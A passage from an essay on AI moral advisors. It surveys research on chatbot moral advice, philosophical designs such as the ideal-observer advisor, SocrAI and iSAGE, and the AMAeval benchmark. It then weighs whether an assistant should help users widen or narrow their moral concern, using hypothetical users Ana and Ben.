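*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked 121 participants how often they consult a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas. About 45 per cent did so at least a few times a week, and 12 per cent never did. The sample was small. The general population probably asks less often, because 43 per cent of the participants used chatbots several times a day for any purpose.

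*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found in two surveys of 695 American adults that more religious people were more open to asking a chatbot for moral advice. This was true both for how religious people said they were and for how often they prayed and attended services. The result may be surprising, since the Vatican has warned against substituting artefacts for God and a Catholic website stripped its AI "priest" of its title within two days.

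Religious people seem to consult chatbots more mainly because they seek more moral advice in general. The researchers, who include the psychologists Helen Zheng and Liane Young, asked about 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI, and people who consulted those more often also tended to consult chatbots more. Seeing chatbots as moral authorities explained a smaller part of the association. The surveys can't establish causation, but they suggest two different kinds of user. Someone who asks a friend, a sister and a chatbot can compare their answers, whereas someone who treats the chatbot as an authority may stop asking the others.

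*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* found more than 20 discussions in which people used AI to interpret religious texts or search for meaning, often because they had nobody to guide them. An assistant could ask Ana early on who else she talks to about this. If she has nobody, it has more reason to suggest other people she could talk to and to be careful with its own opinions.

### Who chose the direction

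In all these experiments, the researchers chose which way to try to shift participants' judgements. In Hong Kong the direction depended on the participant's first rating, and Lyu and colleagues assigned it at random. Users of PEACH, the personality coach, chose their own goals, but its chatbot followed a script and the goals were personality traits. None of these studies combines a modern language model, a direction chosen by the user and a change in whom the user cares about.

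The effect could be larger or smaller when the user has chosen to be persuaded. Ana wants to be persuaded, so she may give arguments a better hearing than someone who took part to earn a few pounds. But her change may also be harder to make, because she has to change what she feels when she sees a pack of chicken thighs, whereas the participants in Hong Kong only had to change a number.

Telling her about the influence may not weaken it much. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. This suggests that an assistant can be open about its methods without making them useless. It is also a reason not to treat a warning as sufficient protection.

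A trial closer to Ana's request would let people name the beings they want to care about more, or less. Half of them, chosen at random, would have conversations with an assistant designed to produce that change. The rest would discuss the same beings for just as long with an assistant not designed to change their concern, so the researchers could separate the effect of trying to change it from the effect of the discussion itself. Some months later, the researchers would measure participants' concern for those beings, record what they had bought or given, and ask their friends whether they had noticed any change. For someone like Ben, the researchers would have to record both how he slept and whether he was still donating. If they measured only his sleep, a conversation that cured his dread by ending his concern for strangers would look like a success.

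## Designs for AI moral advisors

Such a trial would first require deciding how the assistant should work. Philosophers have been designing artificial moral advisors for about a decade, an idea that grew out of a dispute about using drugs to improve people morally. Most of the designs aim to help people live by the values they already have.

### From pills to advice

Moral enhancement is any deliberate attempt to make people morally better by technical means. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think those means should include biological ones. Proposals include using the heart drug propranolol to reduce racial bias and drugs that act on serotonin to reduce aggression. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, report that Persson and Savulescu consider moral enhancement urgent because, in their view, human morality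 evolved in a very different society and is inadequate for the dangers of modern society.

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, replied that the only reliable methods are upbringing, education and whatever makes people think better in general. He also worried that a drug that made people good would remove their freedom to do wrong, which he thought virtue requires. He liked to quote Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand "though free to fall".

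*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* argues that moral enhancement leaves people at least some freedom on either of two views of what freedom requires. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, then a drug that leads them to do what they think right more often leaves them as free as a naturally virtuous person. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines their actions, then no drug can fully determine them either, so some freedom survives. The second argument seems too quick, because a drug could reduce someone's freedom without abolishing it. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* argues more simply that people who are capable of being good may still need help, since temptation often stops them.

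Persson and Savulescu also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that people would keep extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies losing the rest. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything can be a moral enhancement if it denies people the chance to choose to try to be good. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that someone whose actions a machine blocks may keep all their immoral motives, so on some definitions the machine wouldn't morally enhance them.

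A pill that made Ana pity hens would still leave her free to order the chicken, so Harris's worry hardly applies to her. More relevant to her is Lara's objection, in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), that a drug treats a person as a passive recipient even if she consents, because it changes her feelings without involving her reasoning. He accepts that having fewer options doesn't make her less free. But during education or therapy, she could notice each change and reject the ones she disliked. Defenders of enhancement imagine a pill that would only help a selfish person see others more clearly, but Lara replies that nothing so precise is likely soon.

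*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) offers AI advice as a method that opponents of drugs that alter moral feelings could accept. Advice stays outside the body, and the user can ignore it. It should also be easier to assess, since someone whose moral feelings have been changed by a drug has to judge the drug with those changed feelings. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that their advisor solves it only in part, because users would judge the advice by the values they had given the advisor. They argue that opponents of drugs would have to explain what is wrong with AI advice, but they don't claim that it is better than drugs.

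### An advisor that applies the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu start with a shopper who cares about hens but has no time to research farms, so she picks the eggs with the nicest picture on the box. Their AI advisor would do the research for her.

The user first states her moral criteria or chooses a set that experts have prepared, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one. If she has no worked-out view, the software can ask her about particular cases and infer her rules from her answers. It then gathers the relevant facts, compares the available options with her criteria and recommends the one that fits best, and it may rank the others. The advice is always conditional on her accepting those criteria.

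The advisor is modeled on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements in terms of how such an observer would react. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. The advisor would be similarly impartial but would use each person's own values. Experts would add a few filters so that it never recommended killing or stealing, for example.

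Suppose Ana is choosing dinner and cares only about taste and animal welfare. She gives taste a weight of 0.8 and welfare 0.2. On invented ratings out of 10, roast chicken gets 9 for taste and 1 for welfare, and lentils get 5 and 9. The totals are

roast chicken = 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4

lentils = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8

so the advisor recommends the chicken. Lentils would win if she gave welfare a weight of more than a third. But that weight is exactly what Ana wants help changing, and the advisor relies on her to supply it. She could enter the weight she wishes she had, say 0.6, and the advisor would recommend lentils by 7.4 to 4.2. If she always obeyed, she would eat like someone who cares about chickens without yet being one. That might be a reasonable start, since Callard's music student also goes to concerts before she enjoys them, but the advisor would do nothing about the feeling.

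Giubilini and Savulescu do describe an indirect way for users to change their criteria. Someone who enters utilitarian principles may learn that they require him to give away most of his income. He might decide to give a third, or conclude that he isn't a utilitarian. He would be seeking what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, adjusting his principles and particular judgements until they fit together. This process would help Ana less, because she already accepts the unwelcome conclusion about chicken.

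Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that the advisor could use personal stories and games to encourage empathy, and that it might ideally persuade as well as advise. This comes closer to what Ana wants. But software that persuades her to change her criteria can't be guided by those criteria alone, and their proposal lacks enough detail about what else should guide the software.

### An assistant that asks questions

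Lara and Deckers think the ideal-observer advisor leaves its user with too little to do. Once she has chosen her values, she only accepts or rejects recommendations, and she doesn't need to understand how they follow from those values. If the software stopped working, she might decide no better than before she used it. She would also have little reason to question her values, particularly if she thought the machine reliable.

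They propose a Socratic assistant instead. The user gives her own answer to a moral question, the assistant looks for weaknesses in it, and the user has the final word. They mention an early teaching program about Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. The program repeatedly asked users whether the doctors should let Cowart die, then showed them material that might change their minds.

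Lara and Deckers give their assistant six functions. The right-hand column shows how it might apply each one to Ana.

| Function | What the assistant might do for Ana |
|---|---|
| Check the facts | She says most chickens live outdoors, and it shows her the figures for her country |
| Clarify concepts | It asks whether "caring" means feeling sorry for chickens or treating them differently |
| Test the logic | She would never keep a dog in such a shed, and it asks her what the difference is |
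| Compare her view with others | It explains what the main ethical theories and common opinion imply about eating animals |
| Warn her about bad conditions for deciding | It points out that she is tired and hasn't eaten since breakfast |
| Help her carry out a decision | It finds somewhere near her office that serves a good lunch without meat |

The warning about bad conditions could be the most useful function for Ben, who is short of sleep.

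Lara's later version, SocrAI, is a conversational program that does not look like a human or an animal. It would not imitate emotions, because he fears users would become attached to it and easier to manipulate. Users could pause it at any time and ask where its information came from. It would also use virtual reality to show them a situation from someone else's position. Lara wants this to produce cognitive empathy, which means understanding what another person thinks and feels. He leaves out compassionate empathy, which includes wanting to help, because encouraging it would favour a particular value.

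Ana lacks compassion, so SocrAI might give her a better argument for a conclusion she already accepts and still leave her unmoved. Lara replies that a convincing argument can produce feelings, especially if the person has worked it out for herself. That may happen to some users, but it hasn't happened to Ana so far.

Lara excludes compassion to prevent designers from imposing their values on users. But Ana chose the direction of change herself, so an assistant that gave her a compassion exercise at her request wouldn't impose anything. Virtual reality would be riskier. To show Ana life as a hen, programmers would have to guess what a hen feels, and their guess would largely determine what she concluded.

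### A model of the user's past

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes iSAGE, a language model trained on a person's own writing. The user chooses the material, which could include private reflections, social media posts, answers to ethics questionnaires and records of what she has done. The model uses patterns in this material to describe what she seems to value and, from that, to predict what she would probably do now. It also gives reasons and a confidence level, so that she can disagree.

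The proposal assumes that people learn about their values partly by observing their own behaviour, as a friend might. In one example, Alex cares about her family but takes a job with long hours. From her calendar and email, iSAGE detects that she visits her parents less often, and suggests video calls. It also detects that over the past year she has come to prioritise her career over her family. Alex can then decide whether she wants to become that kind of person. Giubilini and colleagues call this self-creation, rather than discovering a self that already existed.

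Ana's records would include years of chicken dinners but almost nothing else about chickens. The model would predict that someone with her history cares little about them and will probably order the chicken tonight, which she already knew when she asked for help. Giubilini and colleagues worry that an environmentalist who learns how far she falls short of her ideals might give up, and they acknowledge that predictions could become self-fulfilling. Both dangers seem serious for someone like Ana, who is trying to change the attitudes and habits her records reflect.

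The model could be more useful once she has started to change. After three months, it could check whether she mentions hens in messages to friends or buys less chicken, which would be better evidence than her own impression. It would still miss whatever leaves no record, such as hesitating in front of the supermarket shelf. The model could also check whether Ben gave less in the months when he read less news. If he gave the same amount, he could stop reading the news every evening without worrying much about the people he helps.

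Giubilini and colleagues also suggest forecasting how a user's values will develop, though they call this highly speculative. Unless Ana has been through a similar change before, her past doesn't show how she behaves after coming to care about an animal she used to ignore. The model would then have to rely on other people's histories, and Paul's and Moss's doubts about such evidence would apply.

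Their last suggestion is that users could consult a second model, trained on the work of someone they admire, such as Peter Singer. This suits Ana better because it would give her a view from outside her own past. But Singer's arguments may not be what she is missing, and she might learn more from the letters of someone who grew fond of hens late in life.

### Values that don't stay still

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue that the ideal-observer advisor is based on a mistaken view of how people make moral judgements, because it assumes that each user has one fairly stable set of values. They say people partly construct their preferences when they need them, depending on how the situation is described and what they have recently experienced. So there is no bias-free moment when a user can enter her true values. A single event, such as watching the video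 of George Floyd's murder, can also change her priorities, and she may follow outdated advice for some time before she thinks to update the software.

Giubilini and Savulescu could answer that their advisor is meant to correct inconsistency. If a man judges the same act differently before and after lunch, he might welcome a reminder of his earlier judgment. Liu and colleagues argue that people need this flexibility to respond to new situations. Both seem right about some cases, but the advisor can't determine from the inconsistency alone whether the man's judgment changed because he learned something or only because of hunger.

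iSAGE is partly an answer to this objection, because it follows values as they change. But it has to decide how much recent evidence should count. In the week after Ana saw the footage, she probably wrote more about chickens than in the previous ten years. If the model relied heavily on that week, it might mistake a shock for a new value. If it averaged over the ten years, it could miss a real change for a long time. It would be better to show her both results and ask which she recognises.

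### Hearing one's own opinions back

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that an advisor that uses a person's own principles could become an echo chamber and would hardly make anyone morally better. Liu and colleagues add that people tend to accept advice that suits them and dismiss the rest, so an advisor that learned from their reactions would gradually stop disagreeing with them.

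Some invented figures show how fast this could happen. Suppose that half of an advisor's suggestions are ones the user likes, and that she accepts 90 per cent of those but only 30 per cent of the others. After each round, the software gives the two types of suggestion in the same proportion as she accepted them. The share she likes then rises from 50 per cent to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 per cent

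and then to 90 and 96 per cent. After three rounds she hears almost nothing unwelcome, though nobody intended to flatter her.

Giubilini and Savulescu expect unwelcome advice to make people reflect. Liu and colleagues doubt that it will, because nothing obliges users to take it seriously. They borrow Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a young man who can't decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he consults a priest, he already has some idea of what that priest will say, so he has partly chosen the answer by choosing the adviser. The same would be true of Ana if she consulted a model of Peter Singer.

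Ana could end up in an echo chamber with either system. iSAGE might repeat her old indifference, while a general assistant that knows about her project might praise every step of it. A designer could reduce the second risk by not training the assistant on her approval and by having it regularly present the best case against what she is doing, though she might still ignore that case.

### Deference and the loss of moral skill

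People who rely on satellite navigation tend to become worse at finding their own way. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, one of Liu's co-authors, has warned that people could lose moral skills in a similar way, which she calls moral deskilling. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue that this would be a greater loss than losing navigation skills, because the ability to judge right and wrong is valuable in itself, while a driver who can't read a map can use a phone instead.

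Landes and colleagues distinguish deference from inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him because she trusts him, she has deferred to him. If he points to the window and she looks for herself, he has inspired her to learn the same fact. Landes and colleagues think people can gain moral understanding only by working things out for themselves, so they want "inspiration machines" that lead users to think rather than "authority machines" that tell them what to do. They count the ideal-observer advisor as an authority machine, and the Socratic assistant and iSAGE as inspiration machines.

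Their assessment of iSAGE seems generous. If it tells Ana that she will probably order the chicken, she may take this as an authoritative statement about who she is. As Landes and colleagues recognise, the wording of advice doesn't determine how people use it. Most diners would hear the question "Are you sure you want the steak?" as a judgment.

Giving reasons may not be enough to prevent deference either. In an experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or an unspecified moral advisor, and included an argument in only some cases. The advice influenced participants' judgements whether or not it came with an argument.

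Some deference is harmless. If Ana asks which eggs come from the best farms, she is relying on the assistant for facts that nobody expects her to check by inspecting the farms herself. Deferring is more dangerous if she asks whether hens matter morally. Experience with phone navigation is only indirect evidence about moral skill, because drivers rarely discuss the route with their phones, whereas someone who often discusses moral questions with an assistant might get better at them.

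Liu and colleagues point out that a good human mentor knows when to step back, but software built to give advice will keep giving it. An assistant could plan to step back gradually. It might discuss every difficult meal with Ana in the first month, only those she raises in the second, and none in the third unless she insists. If she then judges a new case well on her own, such as whether to eat farmed fish, she has probably learned something.

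### Can a questioner be neutral?

Lara says SocrAI would be neutral because it checks how people reason and promotes no particular values. It would require only that their judgements be consistent, clear and true to the facts. He denies that this would make the assistant empty, since many moral positions fail even these tests. He accepts that several incompatible positions would pass.

But choosing a question already steers the conversation. An assistant could ask Ana what a hen goes through in a shed, or what giving up chicken would do to Sunday lunch with her family. Both are fair questions, but if it asked only one of them for a month, her eventual view might well depend on which one it asked. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* also relied mainly on questions and comparisons, and it still changed people's ratings.

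The standards of good reasoning aren't wholly neutral either. Giubilini and colleagues suspect that an emphasis on logical argument favours the view that moral judgements are beliefs, and leaves too little room for emotion. Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to ask users for one ultimate criterion that makes all their judgements coherent. This favours people who have a moral system over those who think that loyalty, fairness and kindness sometimes conflict.

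Lara's commitment to impartiality is even harder to reconcile with neutrality. He thinks moral values must be justifiable from a point of view that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. SocrAI's answer to Ana's question therefore depends on whether "everyone" includes chickens or only humans, and that is decided before she asks. Ben might also object that he owes his children more than equal consideration.

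Perfect neutrality may be impossible, but the assistant could still be fair in a more modest sense. It could ask Ana questions that favour each side, tell her which standards it applies, and let her reject them. She would then have more room to disagree than if it left its assumptions unstated.

### Testing the designs

Galatolo and colleagues turned some of these ideas into a benchmark called AMAeval, which measures how well language models reason about moral problems. It starts from a difficult situation and a broad value, and divides the reasoning into two steps:

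1. Work out what the value requires in this situation.
2. Decide whether a possible action, with its consequences, meets that requirement.

In one example, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor named Lucas to help him die, and the relevant value is sanctity. The first step derives the rule that Lucas should uphold the sanctity of life, and the second concludes that helping the patient die would break that rule. The first step is harder because the model has to find a rule that Lucas would respect the value by following, which takes more than pure logic.

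The researchers used OpenAI's models to generate the situations and the reasoning, and people with at least graduate-level education rated the reasoning. Eighteen openly available language models then rated the same reasoning and produced their own. Another model, trained on the human ratings, graded the reasoning they produced. The table shows the percentage correct for five of the eighteen, with the overall score in the last column.

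| Model | Rating step 1 | Rating step 2 | Producing step 1 | Producing step 2 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 39 | 71 | 70 | 97 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 38 | 67 | 80 | 98 | 61.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 42 | 67 | 64 | 95 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 28 | 69 | 47 | 90 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27 | 49 | 40 | 25 | 24.5 |

The overall score combines the model's ratings with its own reasoning and subtracts a penalty for ratings of the first step that were far from the human ones. For the best model, the average for rating was 52.2 on F1, a measure similar to accuracy, and the average for producing was 83.4. Its ratings of the first step were wrong by 0.84 points on average, so

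score = 0.5 × 52.2 + 0.5 × 83.4 − 10 × (0.84 / 1.5) = 62.2

Larger models generally did better, though the largest in each family usually scored below a smaller one. Nearly all of them were better at applying a rule than at deriving one from a value. Deriving rules matters for Ana because the value "be compassionate" doesn't specify what she should do about her sister's roast chicken.

The high scores for producing arguments should be treated with some caution. The model that marked them agreed with human ratings in only 75 per cent of test cases, so a score of 98 per cent means an unreliable marker approved nearly everything. The researchers also left out closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and models that reason at length before answering. Today's assistants are much more capable than those tested and would probably do better.

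AMAeval takes its values as given, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could help someone acquire a new value. It also involves no users. Lara and Deckers object that people might decide no better once the software stopped working, so a trial with users should measure how well they decide without it. Lyu and colleagues retested people without a chatbot, but their chatbots had argued for a moral theory rather than using Socratic questioning. A fairer test would give some people an assistant that only asks questions and others one that gives verdicts, then compare how the two groups handle new cases without them.

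Researchers have begun to build working systems. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) builds an advisor from several language models that work together, and draws on reflective equilibrium. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) examines how people perceive such advisors and reports that scholars increasingly want them to support reflection rather than act as judges.

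In Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), the philosopher Jon Rueda said that nobody had yet developed SocrAI commercially. Ana can now get something close to it by telling a general assistant to question her without giving verdicts. She could also ask it to suggest a film or a compassion exercise when the questions don't move her. Every few months, she could give it her old messages and ask it to look for signs of change.

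## Widening, narrowing and neutrality

If an assistant helps Ana care more about chickens, must it also help Ben care less about distant strangers?

If people's values are simply their own business, they have a right to govern their own moral concern, and an AI system must help them change it. On this view, helping with a change doesn't mean recommending it, just as a removal firm doesn't recommend the town its customers are moving to. The argument leaves out the strangers, who may lose Ben's donations and have no say in his decision.

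Someone who thinks the assistant should help only with widening must assume both that a wider moral circle is an improvement and that an assistant should help people become better but not worse. The second assumption is less obvious than it looks, since a librarian may think that philosophy does people more good than horoscopes and still lend books on both.

The assistant could also refuse both of them on the ground that no company should influence what millions of people care about, but the company would still have that influence. Each time the assistant helped with dinner and suggested roast chicken without comment, it would take for granted that eating chickens is fine.

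### Is a wider circle a better one?

Widening isn't always better than narrowing. A man who comes to care deeply about a cult leader has widened his circle, and a woman who stops caring about the husband who beat her has narrowed hers. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) define the term so that people can agree that a circle has expanded and still call the expansion a mistake. The more specific claim that needs defending is that it is better to include every sentient being, meaning every being that can suffer or enjoy anything.

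Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, starts from a quarrel over nuts in a tribe. A man who takes someone else's nuts can't defend himself by saying that he gains from it, because nobody else would accept that reason. He might say that good warriors deserve more, but then he must let every equally good warrior have as many. The argument goes on from there:

1. To justify what I do to my group, I need a reason that doesn't depend on my being the one who benefits.
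2. So, from an ethical point of view, my interests count no more than the similar interests of anyone else in the group.
3. "It is my society" is the same kind of reason as "it is me", so it can't justify favouring my society.
4. "It is my species" fails in the same way.
5. The only place to stop is with beings that have no interests. Imagining oneself as a tree, Singer says, yields "a perfect blank".

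Singer compares this reasoning to an escalator. Someone who steps on it intending to go a few metres finds it hard to get off before the end.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the individual to the individual's society. A rule that everyone may put their own people first isn't selfish, because it gives every society the same permission. Singer replies that such a rule needs further support. If people defend it because it works out best for everybody, they already accept that everybody's interests count equally. If they just like it, their liking is one more preference to weigh against others. If they say it is simply true, they must explain what moral truths are and how anyone knows them. But in the preface to the 2011 edition, Singer writes that he has become more open to objective truth in ethics. If there are such truths, a duty to put one's children first could be one of them.

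His method doesn't always favour distant people either. He imagines choosing between dinner with three friends and a visit to his father, who is ill in bed. He puts himself in everyone's position and visits his father, because his father's disappointment would exceed the friends' regrets and his own lost enjoyment combined. Ben could reason the same way about an evening with his children, especially as reading about a famine doesn't help the people in it.

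Anthis and Paez rely on a weaker premise than Singer does. They argue that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent, even if a hen matters less than a person, and that people currently ignore some of them. They report that about 87 per cent of American adults think farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, while only 5 or 6 per cent call themselves vegetarian, so many people are in Ana's position.

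They also consider the danger of widening too far. If a community shares limited resources with beings that don't matter, the ones that do matter will get less. They think leaving beings out has been by far the more common mistake in history, but the record seems less clear. They themselves mention that some societies now care less about dead ancestors and supernatural beings. People sacrificed their cattle to gods for thousands of years, and if those gods didn't exist, that concern was misplaced.

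Jeff Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025) extends the argument to beings that might be sentient. According to Noel Castree's review, published by UTS, the University of Technology Sydney, Sebo finds it hard to exclude farmed insects and future AI systems, and now feels compelled to add microbes and present-day AI systems as well. He accepts that insects might count for less than people. With enough insects, that may not help much. Anthis and Paez put the number of tiny wild animals at over a quintillion (10¹⁸) and the number of humans at about 8 billion. If each tiny animal counted for a millionth of a person, then

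10¹⁸ × 0.000001 / 8,000,000,000 = 125

and together they would outweigh humanity 125 times over. Either people should reorganise their lives around insects, or adding up concern in this way is a mistake. Most people will choose the second answer, but then they need some other account of how much each being matters.

Anthis and Paez think widening should be a priority mainly because of the distant future. Humans may spread to other planets and create vast numbers of sentient beings, some of them digital, and could treat them as badly as people now treat chickens. This is a reason to change a whole society's values, which one woman's concern for hens hardly affects. They also cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano's objection that competition between moral values may be zero-sum. If one company built an assistant that only widened moral circles, its opponents could build one that narrowed them.

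The least controversial part of this case is that every sentient being matters to some extent. That isn't quite enough to support Ana's request, because she already gives chickens a little concern and wants to feel personally responsible for them. It also doesn't count against Ben if strangers move from his inner circle to his outer one, where they would still get moderate concern. To say that Ana would be improving and Ben getting worse, one needs a claim about how much concern each being deserves, and people disagree most about that.

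### What people owe to their own

Most people think that Ben owes his children more than he owes strangers. Philosophers call such duties special obligations. The usual impartial explanation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, is that parents know their own children and are well placed to help them, so everyone does better if parents look after their own. But this explanation no longer applies when a stranger would gain slightly more from the same effort, and few people think a father's duty to his children disappears in such cases.

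Strangers can object that they get less only because they happen to have no well-off relatives. The philosopher W. D. Ross's view suggests the reply that special obligations add to what a person owes without reducing what he owes to everyone else. On this view, a father can owe his children a great deal and still owe strangers as much as a childless man does.

On some evenings, though, Ben can't do both. *Do Associative Duties Really Not Matter?* is about this conflict between duties to one's own people and duties to people in general. *The Justification of Associative Duties* notes that some philosophers accept duties to one's own people only if they never override the demands of moral equality. It also matters whether favouring one's family is permitted or required, a distinction that Lange (2022) uses to organise the debate. If it is only permitted, Ben is free to turn off the news and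 play with his children, but if it is required, he might have to, and an assistant that refused to help would be hindering him from doing his duty.

Neither version supports the belief that he owes strangers nothing. In *The ethical credentials of partiality*, Cottingham argues that an ethics openly based on partiality can still provide good reasons for respect and concern for everyone, because the dispositions of a good character depend on one another. A man who trained himself to be callous toward strangers might find it hard to stay kind to the people close to him.

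The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that partiality needs an impartial justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) reports that he thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. In *The Human Prejudice* he argues that humans matter more to us, and that people who favour them aren't claiming that humans also matter more to the universe, which has no point of view. Racists who have to justify themselves make up facts about the people they mistreat, but people can give "It's a human being" as a reason without making anything up. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking what mental abilities they have.

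Williams also thinks that feeling all the world's suffering as vividly as one's own would be a nightmare, and that anyone who acted on that feeling would want to destroy the planet. He writes that being unable to care equally about everything is "a condition of our existence and our sanity". Ben has experienced a little of this nightmare. But Williams adds that we have reasons to extend our sympathies to more people and to animals, so he gives Ana no reason to drop her request.

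In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against Julian Savulescu, who argues that Williams understates how much favouring one's own species resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Savulescu has a point, because a racist whose false claims have been refuted can still appeal to loyalty. Williams himself warns that lies and violence often accompany loyalty to a group.

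There may also be a limit to how much concern it is good for a person to have. *Moral Saints* (Wolf, 1982) argues that it can be good not to be a saint, meaning someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. While a saint is raising money for Oxfam, he isn't reading novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. He can't take up gourmet cooking, because the same effort could always do more good elsewhere. Wolf suspects that he never really loved these things if he gives them up gladly, and that he suffers from something like self-hatred if he gives them up with regret.

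Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints are nothing like this. St Francis was eccentric, Gandhi offended people by being too truthful, and saints tend to have an exceptional capacity for joy. Whoever is right, Ana is asking for only 6 points on a 90-point scale, which would not make her a saint. Wolf's argument matters more for an assistant that met each success by proposing another group to care about. Such an assistant would be leading its users toward a life that many of them have good reason not to want.

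These philosophers still disagree about this. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) argues that moral diversity isn't a problem for AI to solve and that rules for AI should leave room for it. The disagreement makes "widening is improvement" a poor rule for a company to apply to everyone who asks. Disagreement alone doesn't make every answer equally good, though, since people once disagreed about slavery too.

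### Harder requests

A widening-only rule would also reject some requests that look reasonable. Suppose a woman has spent six years looking after her father, who has dementia. He calls out all night, and she asks an assistant to help her feel less when he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that caring for an elderly parent may force adult children to alter their lives completely. She wants to be able to keep going, and she still treats his needs as a reason to get out of bed, so she isn't asking to lose her moral concern for him. Helping her is probably good for her father too. But a carer who has gone numb may miss signs that he is in pain, so the assistant should also ask whether anyone could take over some nights.

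A soldier on his way to the front might ask an AI assistant to help him feel less for the enemy. If he is afraid of freezing when he has to fire, the assistant could help him stay steady. But if he wants to stop regarding enemy soldiers as people whose lives count, succeeding would remove his main reason for sparing those who surrender. Singer quotes a fifth-century BC Greek tombstone for a man who killed seven others in battle and died "having brought sorrow to no one among all men who dwell on earth". Whoever wrote that did not count the seven or their families. An assistant shouldn't help anyone come to think this way, even for a war it has reason to think just.

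Suppose a man wants to stop caring about an ethnic minority in his town because his new friends despise them and his remaining sympathy embarrasses him. He might say that he owes his friends loyalty. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that members of a community owe one another special duties if they see those duties as personal and as expressing equal concern for every member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a white supremacist organisation might well meet his conditions, and it is hard to see why a shared commitment to mistreating others should create any duty. The assistant should refuse to help this man, but it could still ask him what his friends say about the minority and whether it is true, since their claims are probably false.

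This man and Ben might lose the same few points on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. But Ben would be glad if nobody were worse off, whereas this man wants to get rid of something that restrains him from treating his neighbours badly.

### Harm to others

One way to sort these cases is to apply a version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that the only good reason to restrict people's freedom is to prevent harm to others. An assistant following it would help people widen or narrow their moral concern unless the change put someone else at risk. The principle seems neutral because it doesn't mention moral circles.

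But nobody can apply it without deciding who counts as "others". Consider a worker in a chicken shed who wants to stop pitying the hens. If hens count morally, his request is alarming, because he has power over thousands of them every day, but if they don't, it is like asking for help to get over a fear of heights. The assistant can't answer him without taking a side on whether hens count, which people disagree about.

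An assistant could base its minimum protections on common opinion, which would cover all humans and protect animals from outright cruelty. But common opinion can be badly wrong. Singer points out that Plato was ahead of his time in arguing that Greeks shouldn't enslave other Greeks in war, and Plato still allowed them to enslave non-Greeks. An assistant that followed common opinion in Athens would have treated many requests that now look appalling as harmless. Still, it is better for a company to state its minimum openly than to apply one without admitting it, because users can argue with a stated minimum.

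The principle also needs to specify what counts as harm. If Ben cancels a donation, a family abroad may go without medicine. Some people would call that harming them, and others would say he has only stopped helping. If not helping counts as harm, an assistant that refused Ben would also have to refuse anyone who wanted advice on buying a sofa with money that could have gone to charity. If it doesn't count, the principle allows Ben to stop giving altogether.

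Widening can harm others too. Ana's family may see less of her, just as the people closest to participants lost out in the experiments with a fixed total. Anthis and Paez note that someone who cares about both wild animals and the natural world may have to choose between them, because animals often suffer when nature is left alone. So the principle can't justify a rule that widening is always safe.

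The assistant should still ask about harm, as long as it asks everyone. Who else does this affect, how much power do you have over them, and could you get what you need while still giving weight to their interests? Ana's answers are mostly reassuring. Ben's are too, if he wants to sleep and is willing to set up a regular donation first. If he says he really wants to stop believing he owes strangers anything, the assistant can discuss that with him honestly, and it will find respectable arguments on his side. It needn't design exercises to deaden his sympathy, because he might also lose sympathy for people he never meant to stop caring about, whereas discussion leaves him able to change his mind again.

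### One adviser for everyone

An assistant could treat each user well and still do damage because it has so many of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Assistants have moral leanings, even if nobody put them there on purpose.
2. An assistant that discusses moral questions with hundreds of millions of people will tend to move them all the same way.
3. Each of them can consent to a change in their own values, but not to a change in everybody's.
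4. A society needs people with different moral views, partly so that someone notices its mistakes.
5. So one popular moral adviser could damage a society even if every user had agreed to its influence.

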